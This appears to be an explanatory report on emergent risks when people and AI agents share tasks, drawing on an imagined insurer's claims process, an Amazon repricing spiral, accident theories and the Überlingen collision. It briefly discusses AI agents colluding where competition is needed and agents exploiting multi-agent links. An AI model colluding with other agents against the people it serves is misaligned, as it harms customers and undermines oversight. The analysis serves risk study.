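# Emergent risks in systems of many people and AI agents, and the problem of accountability

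## People and AI agents sharing one task

Emergent risks are risks of harm that arise from how the parts of a system interact and are not visible when each part is examined alone. They have become a practical concern in artificial intelligence because companies now give AI systems work that people used to pass to one another, such as reading a document, deciding what it means and moving the money. When several people and AI systems share a piece of work, a customer or bystander can be harmed even if every person followed the rules and every machine met its specification. It may then be hard to say who should be held accountable. Engineers, economists, philosophers and lawyers have each worked on part of this problem, often before present AI systems existed, and they do not always mean the same thing by the same word.

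### The basic terms

A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce a result none of them produces alone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. After the flood, attention went to the levee that broke, and a new $14.5 billion flood control system followed. But according to the essay, the nearly 1,400 deaths came from a combination of the storm, the levee, hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure, so a better levee deals with only one of the causes.

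The same essay distinguishes harm, a negative effect that has happened, from hazard, the possibility of future harm. Risk measures that possibility. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) follow standard risk management and base risk on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose an insurer underpays one claim in a hundred by £50 and wrongly refuses one claim in ten thousand that was worth £5,000. Each error causes an average loss of 50 pence per claim (0.01 × £50, or 0.0001 × £5,000), but the average doesn't show how much worse the refusal is for a household that then cannot repair its roof.

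An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats, with some freedom from step-by-step instruction. Most agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as a database query, and feeds the result back as new input. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent, however good its answers are. They use "planning" as shorthand for output that one would associate with planning if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

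An agent's capabilities depend on its tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts these into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. An agent's autonomy depends instead on how someone has configured it. The same coding agent can stop for approval at every step or carry out many steps from a single instruction, and its owner can switch between these modes without changing the model.

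A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They may be linked by messages or by a folder they both write to, so two agents can influence each other even if nobody meant to connect them. Two running copies of one model, each with its own material to work on, count as two agents.

In a distributed human-AI partnership, several people and several AI systems, often in different organisations, share one task. Each person, model, agent or organisation involved is a component of the partnership. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how people at work increasingly supervise networks of agents where they once used one tool, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input. The paper synthesises earlier literature and contributes no new data. It identifies a weakness it calls authority confusion, in which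 an ambiguous design blurs who is entitled to decide what.

Someone bears moral responsibility for a harm if others can fairly blame them for it or expect them to repair it. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, with or without fault. A firm can be liable without anyone being much to blame, since it may have to pay for damage that none of its managers could have foreseen. Reid and colleagues hold that nobody can sanction an AI, and that a person or organisation should therefore be answerable for each agent.

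### An insurer's claims process

An imaginary insurer covers homes against water damage. A pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen, and the customer, or an AI agent on the customer's phone, files a claim. An intake agent, which the insurer rents from one supplier, extracts what it can from the photographs and the plumber's invoice and fills in a record with fixed fields: policy number, date of the incident, amount claimed, and documents attached. An assessment agent from a second supplier receives the record, compares it with the policy wording, and recommends a sum, with a confidence score.

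If the sum is below £1,000 and the score is high, a payment agent built by the insurer's own staff pays at once. All other claims go to a human reviewer, who can approve, change or reject the recommendation. Her quota is 80 claims in an eight-hour day, or six minutes each. A claims manager sets the quota and the £1,000 limit.

| Component | Acts for | What it receives or observes | What it directs or changes |
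|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own agent | The customer | The decision and the stated reason | The wording and timing of the claim; it can file again |
| Intake agent (first supplier) | The insurer | The customer's documents | The record that the assessment agent receives |
| Assessment agent (second supplier) | The insurer | The record and the policy wording | The recommendation and score, and so whether a person looks at the claim |
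| Payment agent | The insurer | The sum, the score and any decision by the reviewer | The transfer of money |
| Human reviewer | The insurer | The recommendation, the score and a summary; the original documents if she opens them | The outcome of the claims that reach her |
| Claims manager | The insurer | Weekly totals of claims closed, time taken and complaints | The quota, the £1,000 limit, the supplier contracts |
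| The two suppliers | Themselves | Logs of their own agent only | Updates to their own agent |

Nobody in this arrangement follows a claim from the photographs to the payment. The reviewer never sees the claims that the payment agent settles alone, so she cannot notice a pattern among them. If the first supplier changes how the intake agent handles invoices, the second supplier can tell only from the records it receives. The manager, who has the most power to change the process, sees it in the least detail.

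The insurer also has no control over the customers' agents, although every later step in the process works on what they send. If these agents begin to file again after each refusal, with slightly different wording, the reviewer's queue grows even though no one at the insurer has changed anything.

Pieces of this process already exist. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed-field records for hand-offs between agents, such as one that a claims-triage agent passes to an assessment agent. They also mention Nemo, a system at the insurer Allianz that assesses and resolves simple claims within set procedures. Specialist firms sell agents as a service, and consumers' agents have begun to use companies' customer services. Reid and colleagues caution that a company may believe it governs every agent in its system, but be wrong as soon as a customer or supplier uses an agent to deal with it. They build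 three tiers of governance on the difference between systems in which one company governs every agent and systems that include other parties' agents.

Systems in which many people and AI agents share one task are somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. In the tightly limited customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues heard about, one agent typically passes the full original context to the next, and often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding between agents.

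### How common such arrangements are

Large companies now commonly use agents, but far fewer connect them to one another, and most published figures measure only use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran between 4 May and 8 June. At organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40 per cent of respondents said that they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. This measure requires scaling in only one function, and it doesn't distinguish a firm with fifty unconnected agents from one whose agents pass work to each other. Only 44 of the respondents whom McKinsey asked about agents in particular functions worked in insurance, too few to show how common the invented claims process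 would be.

In a Deloitte survey of 501 senior leaders at US companies, run from April to June, 15 per cent reported scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployments, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Another 43 per cent were expanding their use of agents, and 42 per cent were still testing small numbers. These shares add up to 100 per cent without including any companies that have no agents, so the 15 per cent is probably a share of adopters and too high for businesses in general. In a related Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, 9 per cent said that their companies use agents able to coordinate work safely across company applications, according to Sostav's Russian-language report *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

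Reid and colleagues are even more sceptical. They consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and concluded that in mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". The exceptions they allow are commercial coding agents, which start helper agents to work on parts of a job in parallel, and the assistants of different employees, which may encounter each other in a shared document or calendar. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

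The gap between this and Deloitte's 15 per cent may partly reflect wording, since an executive can reasonably call a chain of simple hand-offs "orchestrated". Executives also have some reason to describe their companies as ahead. The consultations, however, covered a small, selected group. The share of companies with deliberately connected agents is probably below 15 per cent, though neither source can establish the exact figure. Eighteen months earlier, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. That still seems true of groups deliberately designed to work across a business, but no longer of those used in programming.

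The answer also depends heavily on what an agent is allowed to do. In a study of large US companies, PYMNTS, a business news and research firm, found that 89 per cent use agentic AI, but only 20 per cent would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. About 78 per cent would limit them to reading company directories. An agent under that limit could not do the work of any of the three agents in the insurer's process.

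All these numbers come from what respondents chose to report. Stein instead collected 177,436 publicly available tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs and data. Over that period, the share of use going to tools that take actions, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Most of these action tools support moderately consequential work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads.

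This is the closest thing to a measurement of use, but Stein infers use from downloads. He has download data for only 42,498 of the tools, and he cannot see whether people run the tools they download. His data also exclude tools that companies keep private. The data show that agents are gaining the means to change things in the world, but not how often those agents work on a shared task.

News Anyway reports that 61 per cent of the leaders in Deloitte's survey expect agents to run most of their processes by 2030 with little or no human involvement, while 16 per cent say that their processes are ready for that today. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* describes a separate survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers by Salesforce and Deloitte. The two companies estimate that the average large organisation has 12 agents now and project that it will have 20 by 2027.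 Salesforce sells agents, so its projection may be too high. The same respondents said that only 27 per cent of their organisations' applications connect with one another, which suggests that connecting the agents will take longer than buying them.

Developers and official testers still mostly examine one model at a time. One reason is that a single company controls the model and can run standard tests on it, whereas different firms own the parts of a working system. Another is that even single agents present many unsolved problems, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Passing every such test does not show that the intake agent, the assessment agent, the payment agent and a reviewer with six minutes per claim are safe together.

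## What makes a risk emergent

Testing a single component misses an emergent risk because nothing is wrong with the component on its own. This differs from missing a harm because the tester tried too few cases.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for two different relations between a whole and its parts. In weak emergence, which Mark Bedau defined, someone who knows the parts and their rules can derive what the whole will do, but only by working through how the parts interact, typically in a step-by-step simulation. A traffic jam on a road without an accident is an example. One driver's habits aren't enough to predict the jam, but a simulation of enough drivers braking in response to one another will produce it. In strong emergence, as David Chalmers defines it, nobody could derive the behaviour of the whole from facts about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers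 proposes consciousness as an example.

People who study risk need only the concept of weak emergence, because nothing in the cases they describe suggests that a sufficiently detailed simulation would fail to reproduce them. Simulating people is harder than simulating software, but that is a practical limit. If a harm were strongly emergent, engineers could not foresee it from knowing the parts and how they interact, and could learn of it only by watching the whole system run.

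Definitions in the risk literature can blur the difference. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that cannot be deduced from the single components but arises through their interaction. The first half of this definition sounds like strong emergence, but the second half shows that the deduction fails because separate descriptions of the components leave out how they interact.

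The Fraunhofer study also uses Fromm's classification, which sorts emergence by the feedback from the whole to its parts. Type I has no such feedback, as in a clock, whose parts do fixed jobs, or in waves on water. In type II, the whole influences the parts that produce it. If some of this influence reinforces change and some dampens it, the system settles down (type IIa). If all of it pushes one way, the system becomes unstable (type IIb), as in a nuclear chain reaction, where each fission releases neutrons that cause more fissions. Type III combines many feedback loops, sometimes with sudden adaptation when the environment changes, as when mammals spread after the dinosaurs died out. Type IV, which Fromm calls strong emergence, covers the appearance of entirely new systems, such as life or culture.

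Darius and colleagues connect types II and III with risk, and consider IIb a likely source of systemic risk, meaning risk to a large part of a system or a society. Their example is language models trained on web pages written by earlier models. Errors in the earlier models' text enter the new models' training data, and the new models then produce more errors. If people correct the text first, the same arrangement can be a stable IIa system. In type III systems, they warn of echo chambers and of agents that keep adapting until no one can understand their joint behaviour. They set type IV aside because they know of no multi-agent system that produces it.

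They set type I aside too, partly because engineers can specify and test its deterministic parts in advance. But deterministic parts can also form a feedback loop, as two very simple programs did in 2011, and then testing each part separately is not enough.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

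Eisen kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each rule made some commercial sense. profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and relied on its excellent customer ratings to attract an order. It would then have bought profnath's copy to fill the order, so its price had to cover that purchase.

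Starting from the prices in Gawker, the two rules give the following series, to the nearest dollar.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

The calculation closely matches what Eisen saw. On his second day both prices were near $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart, which fits the period after profnath's second change and before bordeebook's. That evening bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57, within a dollar of the calculated figure. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, about $41 below the calculated price for round 10.

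A full round multiplies each price by the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so after n rounds the price is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power n. The price grows without limit if the product is greater than 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and falls towards zero if it is less than 1.

Whether prices rise or fall depends on both sellers' factors. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would have pushed the price up, given enough time. But if a rival had undercut bordeebook by 25 per cent, bordeebook's 27 per cent mark-up would have led to falling prices, because 0.75 × 1.270589 is about 0.953.

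On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that four days later the price had risen to $237.19. Applying the old factors to the new starting prices does not give that figure, so one of the sellers had probably changed something.

### Failure, misuse, accumulation and surprise

Neither program made a calculating error. Eisen points out that both lacked a "sanity check", and an upper limit in either program would have stopped the spiral. Omitting the limit was careless, and one could call it a component failure, but it didn't cause the prices to rise. If profnath had kept its price at $100, bordeebook's program would have set its own at $127.06 and left it there. A safeguard can be worth adding to a component even when the problem starts in the interaction between components.

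The spiral did not involve misuse either, since it could happen without anyone wanting the price to rise. Misuse could have followed, because an outsider could predict the sellers' next prices to five digits. Eisen and the people he talked to began to wonder how someone might exploit the sellers this way.

In simple accumulation, each part adds harm that one could measure by examining that part alone. If the insurer's intake agent misreads one invoice in a hundred, 10,000 claims will contain about 100 misread invoices. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour from "mere accumulations", but one of their examples shows how small the difference can be. They imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. A thousand such assistants waste roughly a thousand times as many reservations as one does. If the assistants also start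 to book earlier because they keep finding restaurants full, each one changes what the others do, and multiplying one assistant's waste by a thousand no longer gives the total.

Surprise is a poor test of emergence because it depends on what the observer knows. After watching the price rise for a few days, Eisen could calculate the next price and was no longer surprised, but the rise was still emergent because it came from the interaction of two programs. A burst pipe surprises a homeowner but isn't emergent.

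### The interaction test

These distinctions suggest testing whether a risk is emergent by keeping the components fixed, changing only how they affect one another, and seeing whether the harm appears or disappears. If profnath's program had taken 0.9983 of a fixed list price of $100 instead of bordeebook's latest price, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $126.84, and neither price would have moved again. Both programs would have used the same multipliers as before, but there would have been no spiral because profnath's price would no longer have depended on bordeebook's.

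*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of reasoning for groups of language-model agents. The people who build such a group decide which agents see which outputs, in what order they act and how much they remember. An experimenter can change these settings one at a time. A setting probably helps to cause a collective pattern if changing it changes the pattern, and probably doesn't if the pattern persists. The paper also recommends making the agents less alike. That can be informative, but it replaces components, so it doesn't test interaction alone.

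An experiment by the same group shows how the method can weaken a claim, in this case that agents herd towards whatever others have liked. Agents browsed a simulated news feed of 48 items and chose which to endorse. The researchers shuffled the order on every visit, and either hid earlier endorsements, let them build up naturally, or planted them. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. A visible endorsement made an item near the top more likely to be chosen, but further endorsements had no systematic additional effect. Items far down the feed got almost no attention, however popular they seemed.

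Most of the agents' behaviour therefore came from a preference for the top of a list, which researchers could find by testing a single agent with a single feed. If a platform showed every agent the same ranking, the agents would converge on the same stories without reacting to one another. Only the smaller effect of visible endorsements passes the interaction test. The experiment is reported in an unpublished manuscript, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the details.

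The test can also give a false positive. Suppose the intake agent reads £500 as £5,000 and the payment agent pays the larger sum. Cutting the link between them prevents the overpayment, although the cause is an ordinary reading error. So the tester also has to examine each component separately. A harm counts as emergent if every component meets its own standard when examined alone and the harm depends on how the components are connected.

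Examining a component "alone" requires choosing which inputs to test, and that choice is partly a matter of judgement. A tester who gave bordeebook's program a rival price of $2 million would have noticed the missing limit at once. It is probably fairest to test the range of inputs that the component's owner had reason to expect, but people can disagree about that range, especially after something has gone wrong.

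A tester also has to know which links exist. Darius and colleagues cite the computer scientist Rushby, who describes two ways safe components can form an unsafe system. They may interact in ways nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly along a path everyone knew about. The booksellers had set up their programs to follow a rival's price, so the path was known. At the invented insurer, the claims manager may not know that customers' agents refile refused claims, in which case she can't test that link.

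### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues give the most detailed taxonomy of such risks. They divide failures into three modes according to what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. They also list seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can cause these failures, and stress that the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete. They exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

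This rule covers more risks than the interaction test, because a risk may require many agents without requiring them to influence one another. The verdicts in the right-hand column below are this report's, not Hammond and colleagues', and come from applying the test to their categories.

| Category | Meaning | Does it pass the interaction test? |
|---|---|---|
| *Failure modes* | | |
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that do not fit together | Yes |
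| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Yes, if the agents respond to one another; otherwise it may be accumulation |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where others need them to compete | Yes, if each would compete when acting independently |
| *Risk factors* | | |
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another does not | Yes, if sharing the information removes the harm |
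| Network effects | Small changes to agents or links alter the whole network | Yes for errors that spread; usually no for errors that agents share from the start |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful traits | Mostly no, once the trait is part of the agent |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and produce runaway or erratic behaviour | Yes |
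| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | Usually yes |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Yes, by definition |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the presence of many agents | In part: the attack is misuse, but its spread can depend on the links |

Errors that agents share from the start are the least obvious case. If fifty insurers rent the same assessment agent and it misreads a clause, all fifty make the same mistake even though their systems never communicate. The error comes from the agent itself. How the agents are arranged matters only if someone was relying on one to catch another's mistakes, since two copies with the same blind spot are a poor check on each other.

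Selection pressures are hard to classify because the interaction happened earlier, while the agent was being trained. Competition during training may have made an agent aggressive, but a tester can now observe that aggression without any rivals present, so the agent would fail a test of individual components. Hammond and colleagues similarly treat these pressures as a matter of individual agents' behaviour and reserve "emergent agency" for the collective.

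Collusion fits the test well in principle. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that collusion can arise even when none of the agents is misaligned and each successfully pursues the goal its owner gave it. The argument relies on other researchers' market simulations, so its strength depends on how the simulated agents behave when they don't interact. There is much less evidence for emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of it "necessarily quite speculative", and it is the only one of their ten categories for which they offer no dedicated case study.

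The booksellers appear twice in the taxonomy, as an amusing footnote to collusion and as a simple example of a feedback loop. They fit better as a feedback loop, because colluding sellers raise prices to earn more, and a $23 million textbook that no one will buy earns nothing.

### Whether "emergent" is only a word for carelessness

A sceptic can say that "emergent" is just a label for risks that nobody tried to predict, and the booksellers' case seems to support this. A formula gives the price after any number of rounds without a simulation, so on a strict reading of Bedau's definition the case is hardly emergent. The price spiral was also easy to notice. At one round a day, the price would take about six weeks to rise from $106.23 to $1.73 million, so if the spiral started near an ordinary price, both sellers went a long time without checking their listings.

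The sceptic is right that an emergent harm can be predictable and that someone may be at fault for not predicting it. Calling the harm emergent does not excuse anyone, but it does indicate what a person would have needed to examine. The owner of bordeebook could not have worked out from his own factor, 1.270589, whether his price would rise or fall, because that also depended on profnath's factor. He had to look at both programs together or watch the two prices for a couple of days.

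Some cases are harder to predict. Hammond and colleagues review theoretical work in which several learning agents adapt to one another and their behaviour becomes chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. In some of these models, chaos becomes the normal outcome as the number of agents grows. Even someone who knows every rule cannot forecast a chaotic system far ahead, because no measurement of the starting point is exact. As of early 2025, they knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems. Other systems fall between the booksellers and chaos, and a team could simulate them if it had the other companies' rules, which it usually doesn't.

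A better-supported objection is that many reported cases of emergence follow from traits that are visible in a single model. The news-feed agents are one example, and experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, are another. Populations of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and each new generation could inherit strategies that had worked before. Claude agents cooperated in about 80 to 90 per cent of cases. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent. The game was the same for all three, so the differences came from the models. These models are old by now, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

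However, that comparison reverses the interaction test by changing the components and keeping the interaction fixed. It shows that the models' traits mattered, but it can't rule out that the interaction mattered too. A visible trait can also be harmless until it is combined with another. For example, anyone could see bordeebook's mark-up, and a 27 per cent mark-up is not unusual.

A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows the same thing with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. In 40 simulated scenes, the mixed pair failed to clear a path 31 times, although each model followed the rule it had learned. Models without this training failed only twice.

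This result doesn't fully establish that mixing the models caused the failure, because the comparison models had no special training and so were different components. A stricter experiment would also have paired two US-trained models with each other, and two India-trained ones. If those pairs cleared the road, the mixture would be the cause. They very likely would, but the published comparison didn't include them.

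Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery and others as stronger evidence against the objection. In it, groups of language-model agents developed a shared bias even when the individual agents showed none in isolation. The researchers first tested single agents for the bias. Without that test, a reader cannot tell an emergent harm from a flaw that every copy of the model already had.

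## Accidents in which the parts work as designed

Decades before companies had AI agents, engineers and sociologists were studying harmful interactions between parts, mainly in nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation. They still disagree about whether the resulting accidents are preventable and when an extra safeguard makes a system safer.

### Complexity and coupling

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut, believed the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident, and in *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that systems with two particular properties will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully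 people run them. By "normal" he meant that the accidents follow from the structure of the system, not that they happen often.

One property is interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot readily see. This often happens when one part does two jobs. If the device that cools one tank also heats another, a single fault upsets both, and the operators see two seemingly unrelated problems. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault at one station disturbs the next, and people can see why.

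The other property is tight coupling, which means that one event triggers the next with little time or slack to intervene. A university is loosely coupled, since it can postpone a lecture if the lecturer falls ill. Operators of a chemical reactor often cannot pause a reaction while they work out what has gone wrong. Perrow placed industries and institutions on a chart with these two properties as its axes.

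| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected system accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because these properties require opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, people on the spot need to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling leaves no time for that, so responses have to be centrally controlled and drilled. He thought no organisation could fully do both.

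He was also wary of safeguards. An added safety device is one more part that can interact with the others, and it may hide small faults or tempt managers to run the system harder. The Fermi reactor near Detroit had a safety feature that its builders added late in the design. In 1966 a piece of metal from that feature came loose inside the reactor and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

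Perrow's typical accident still begins with several small failures, like the stuck valve, that combine in a way nobody foresaw. An emergent harm can occur without any component failing, as it did with the two booksellers' programs. Perrow's theory therefore covers many accidents that would not pass the interaction test.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied why accidents were so rare in the same kinds of system. They spent long periods on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant. On a carrier, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a short, crowded deck, and much of the crew is young and stays only a short time. By Perrow's reasoning, carriers should have far more accidents than they do.

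The researchers found that in these organisations orders came from the top during routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop flight operations. Crews trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and checked each other's work. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick, writing with Roberts, described the result as a "collective mind", meaning that each person acts while considering how their actions fit with everyone else's.

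If this is right, people can combine central control with local judgement, and Perrow's dilemma is less strict than he thought. But the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. A carrier also has an unusually disciplined workforce and a large budget.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. The military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, so high-reliability theory should have held there. Sagan instead found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed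 fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, and added that organisations often learn little from close calls because the people involved have reasons to hide or play down their mistakes. He has strong evidence that safeguards often misfired, but weaker evidence that disaster was bound to follow eventually, since someone did stop the planes, as the Berkeley group would have hoped. Neither theory predicts a rate of accidents, so a long safe period or a single crash cannot show which is right.

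### Drift towards the limit

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how a safe system can become unsafe without anyone deciding to take a risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described everyday work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than staff can bear, and the point where an accident becomes possible. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, which people usually cannot see until they cross it.

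Each step can be sensible on its own. Suppose the insurer's claims manager raises the limit for automatic payment from £1,000 to £1,200, gets no complaints, and raises it again the next quarter. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of how much safety margin is left. Other departments may be doing the same, each relying on a margin that someone else is using up.

Rasmussen's account helps explain why an accident can follow years of apparently safe practice. It is less helpful in advance, because almost any gain in efficiency looks like drift in hindsight. His remedy was to make the boundary visible and teach people to work near it, which requires someone to find it first.

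### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built on Rasmussen's work. In her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety depends on whether controllers keep the system within safe limits. A controller can be a person, a program, a company or a regulator. It acts on something below it, receives feedback, and chooses its next action based on its picture of the system's current state. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even though nothing has broken. A control structure is a map of what each controller directs and what feedback it receives.

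Leveson and her colleagues objected that Perrow had confused safety with reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still do something dangerous. Duplicating a part protects against breakage but not against a bad specification, because the duplicate follows the same specification. They also found his two categories too vague to sort industries with confidence. They rejected his pessimism, since engineers can often redesign a system so that its parts interact less or its operators have more time.

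This last objection seems right for many engineered systems, but it doesn't fully answer Perrow. He never denied that people could simplify some systems, but he doubted whether they could foresee the important interactions in the ones they left complex. Leveson's approach depends on a method that finds those interactions.

Her method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes how the finished analysis lets engineers trace every safety requirement back to a hazard and a loss. STPA has four steps, which the claims process can illustrate.

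1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. A family that cannot repair its roof is a loss. The hazard is that the insurer has closed a valid claim without payment, because someone can still reopen it before the roof gives way.
2. They draw the control structure, including feedback.
3. They examine every control action for ways in which it could be unsafe.
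4. They look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe action, such as a delayed message or a mistaken belief.

In the third step, the analysts consider four kinds of unsafe control action:

- A controller does not give an action when safety requires it. The assessment agent fails to send a doubtful claim to the reviewer.
- A controller gives an action that is unsafe in the circumstances. The payment agent pays a claim that the customer has withdrawn.
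- An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The payment leaves before the reviewer's rejection arrives.
- An action stops too soon or goes on too long. The insurer ends payments for temporary housing before the home is habitable.

Any of these can happen without an agent malfunctioning. However, the analysts can examine only the links they know about, and a large system has so many control actions that examining them becomes slow and expensive.

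### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided above the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard. A Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. A controller in Zurich was guiding both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), reconstructs the night.

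Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. Each unit picks up signals from nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach every second. At that altitude, it issues a warning when less than 48 seconds remain and an instruction to the pilots at less than 35. The two units coordinate, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS is rule-based automation that uses thresholds engineers chose in advance, and it does not learn.

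The collision had two layers of protection, the controller and TCAS, with several people and machines in each.

| Who or what directs | What it directs | Feedback it received | What it lacked that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss air traffic company (Skyguide) | Staffing, technical work, written instructions | Knew for years that one controller worked alone on quiet nights | An assessment of the risks of that night's work |
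| Controller in Zurich | Both crews, by radio | Radar picture, renewed every 12 seconds; crews' reports | A visual conflict alert; any automatic notice of TCAS instructions |
| TCAS unit in each aircraft | Its own crew, by spoken instruction | Height, distance and direction of the other aircraft | Any knowledge of what the controller had ordered |
| Tupolev crew | The Tupolev | The controller, TCAS, a view of the other aircraft's lights | A clear rule on whom to obey |
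| Boeing crew | The Boeing | TCAS, radio | A free radio channel for reporting its descent at once |

The controller had less support than usual. Technicians were changing how the company divided its airspace, so the radar ran in a reduced mode without the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the direct telephone lines, and the backup telephone had a fault. His colleague had gone to rest, as was customary on quiet nights. A delayed Airbus then approached nearby Friedrichshafen airport, so he had to move between two workstations with two radio frequencies while repeatedly trying to phone the airport.

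A controller in the German city of Karlsruhe saw the danger on his radar two minutes before the collision. Staff there phoned Zurich eleven times but could not get through, and the rules did not allow them to direct aircraft in another centre's area without coordinating first. The remaining events took place within about 100 seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which an order to descend would have kept the prescribed distance |
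| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units warn their crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
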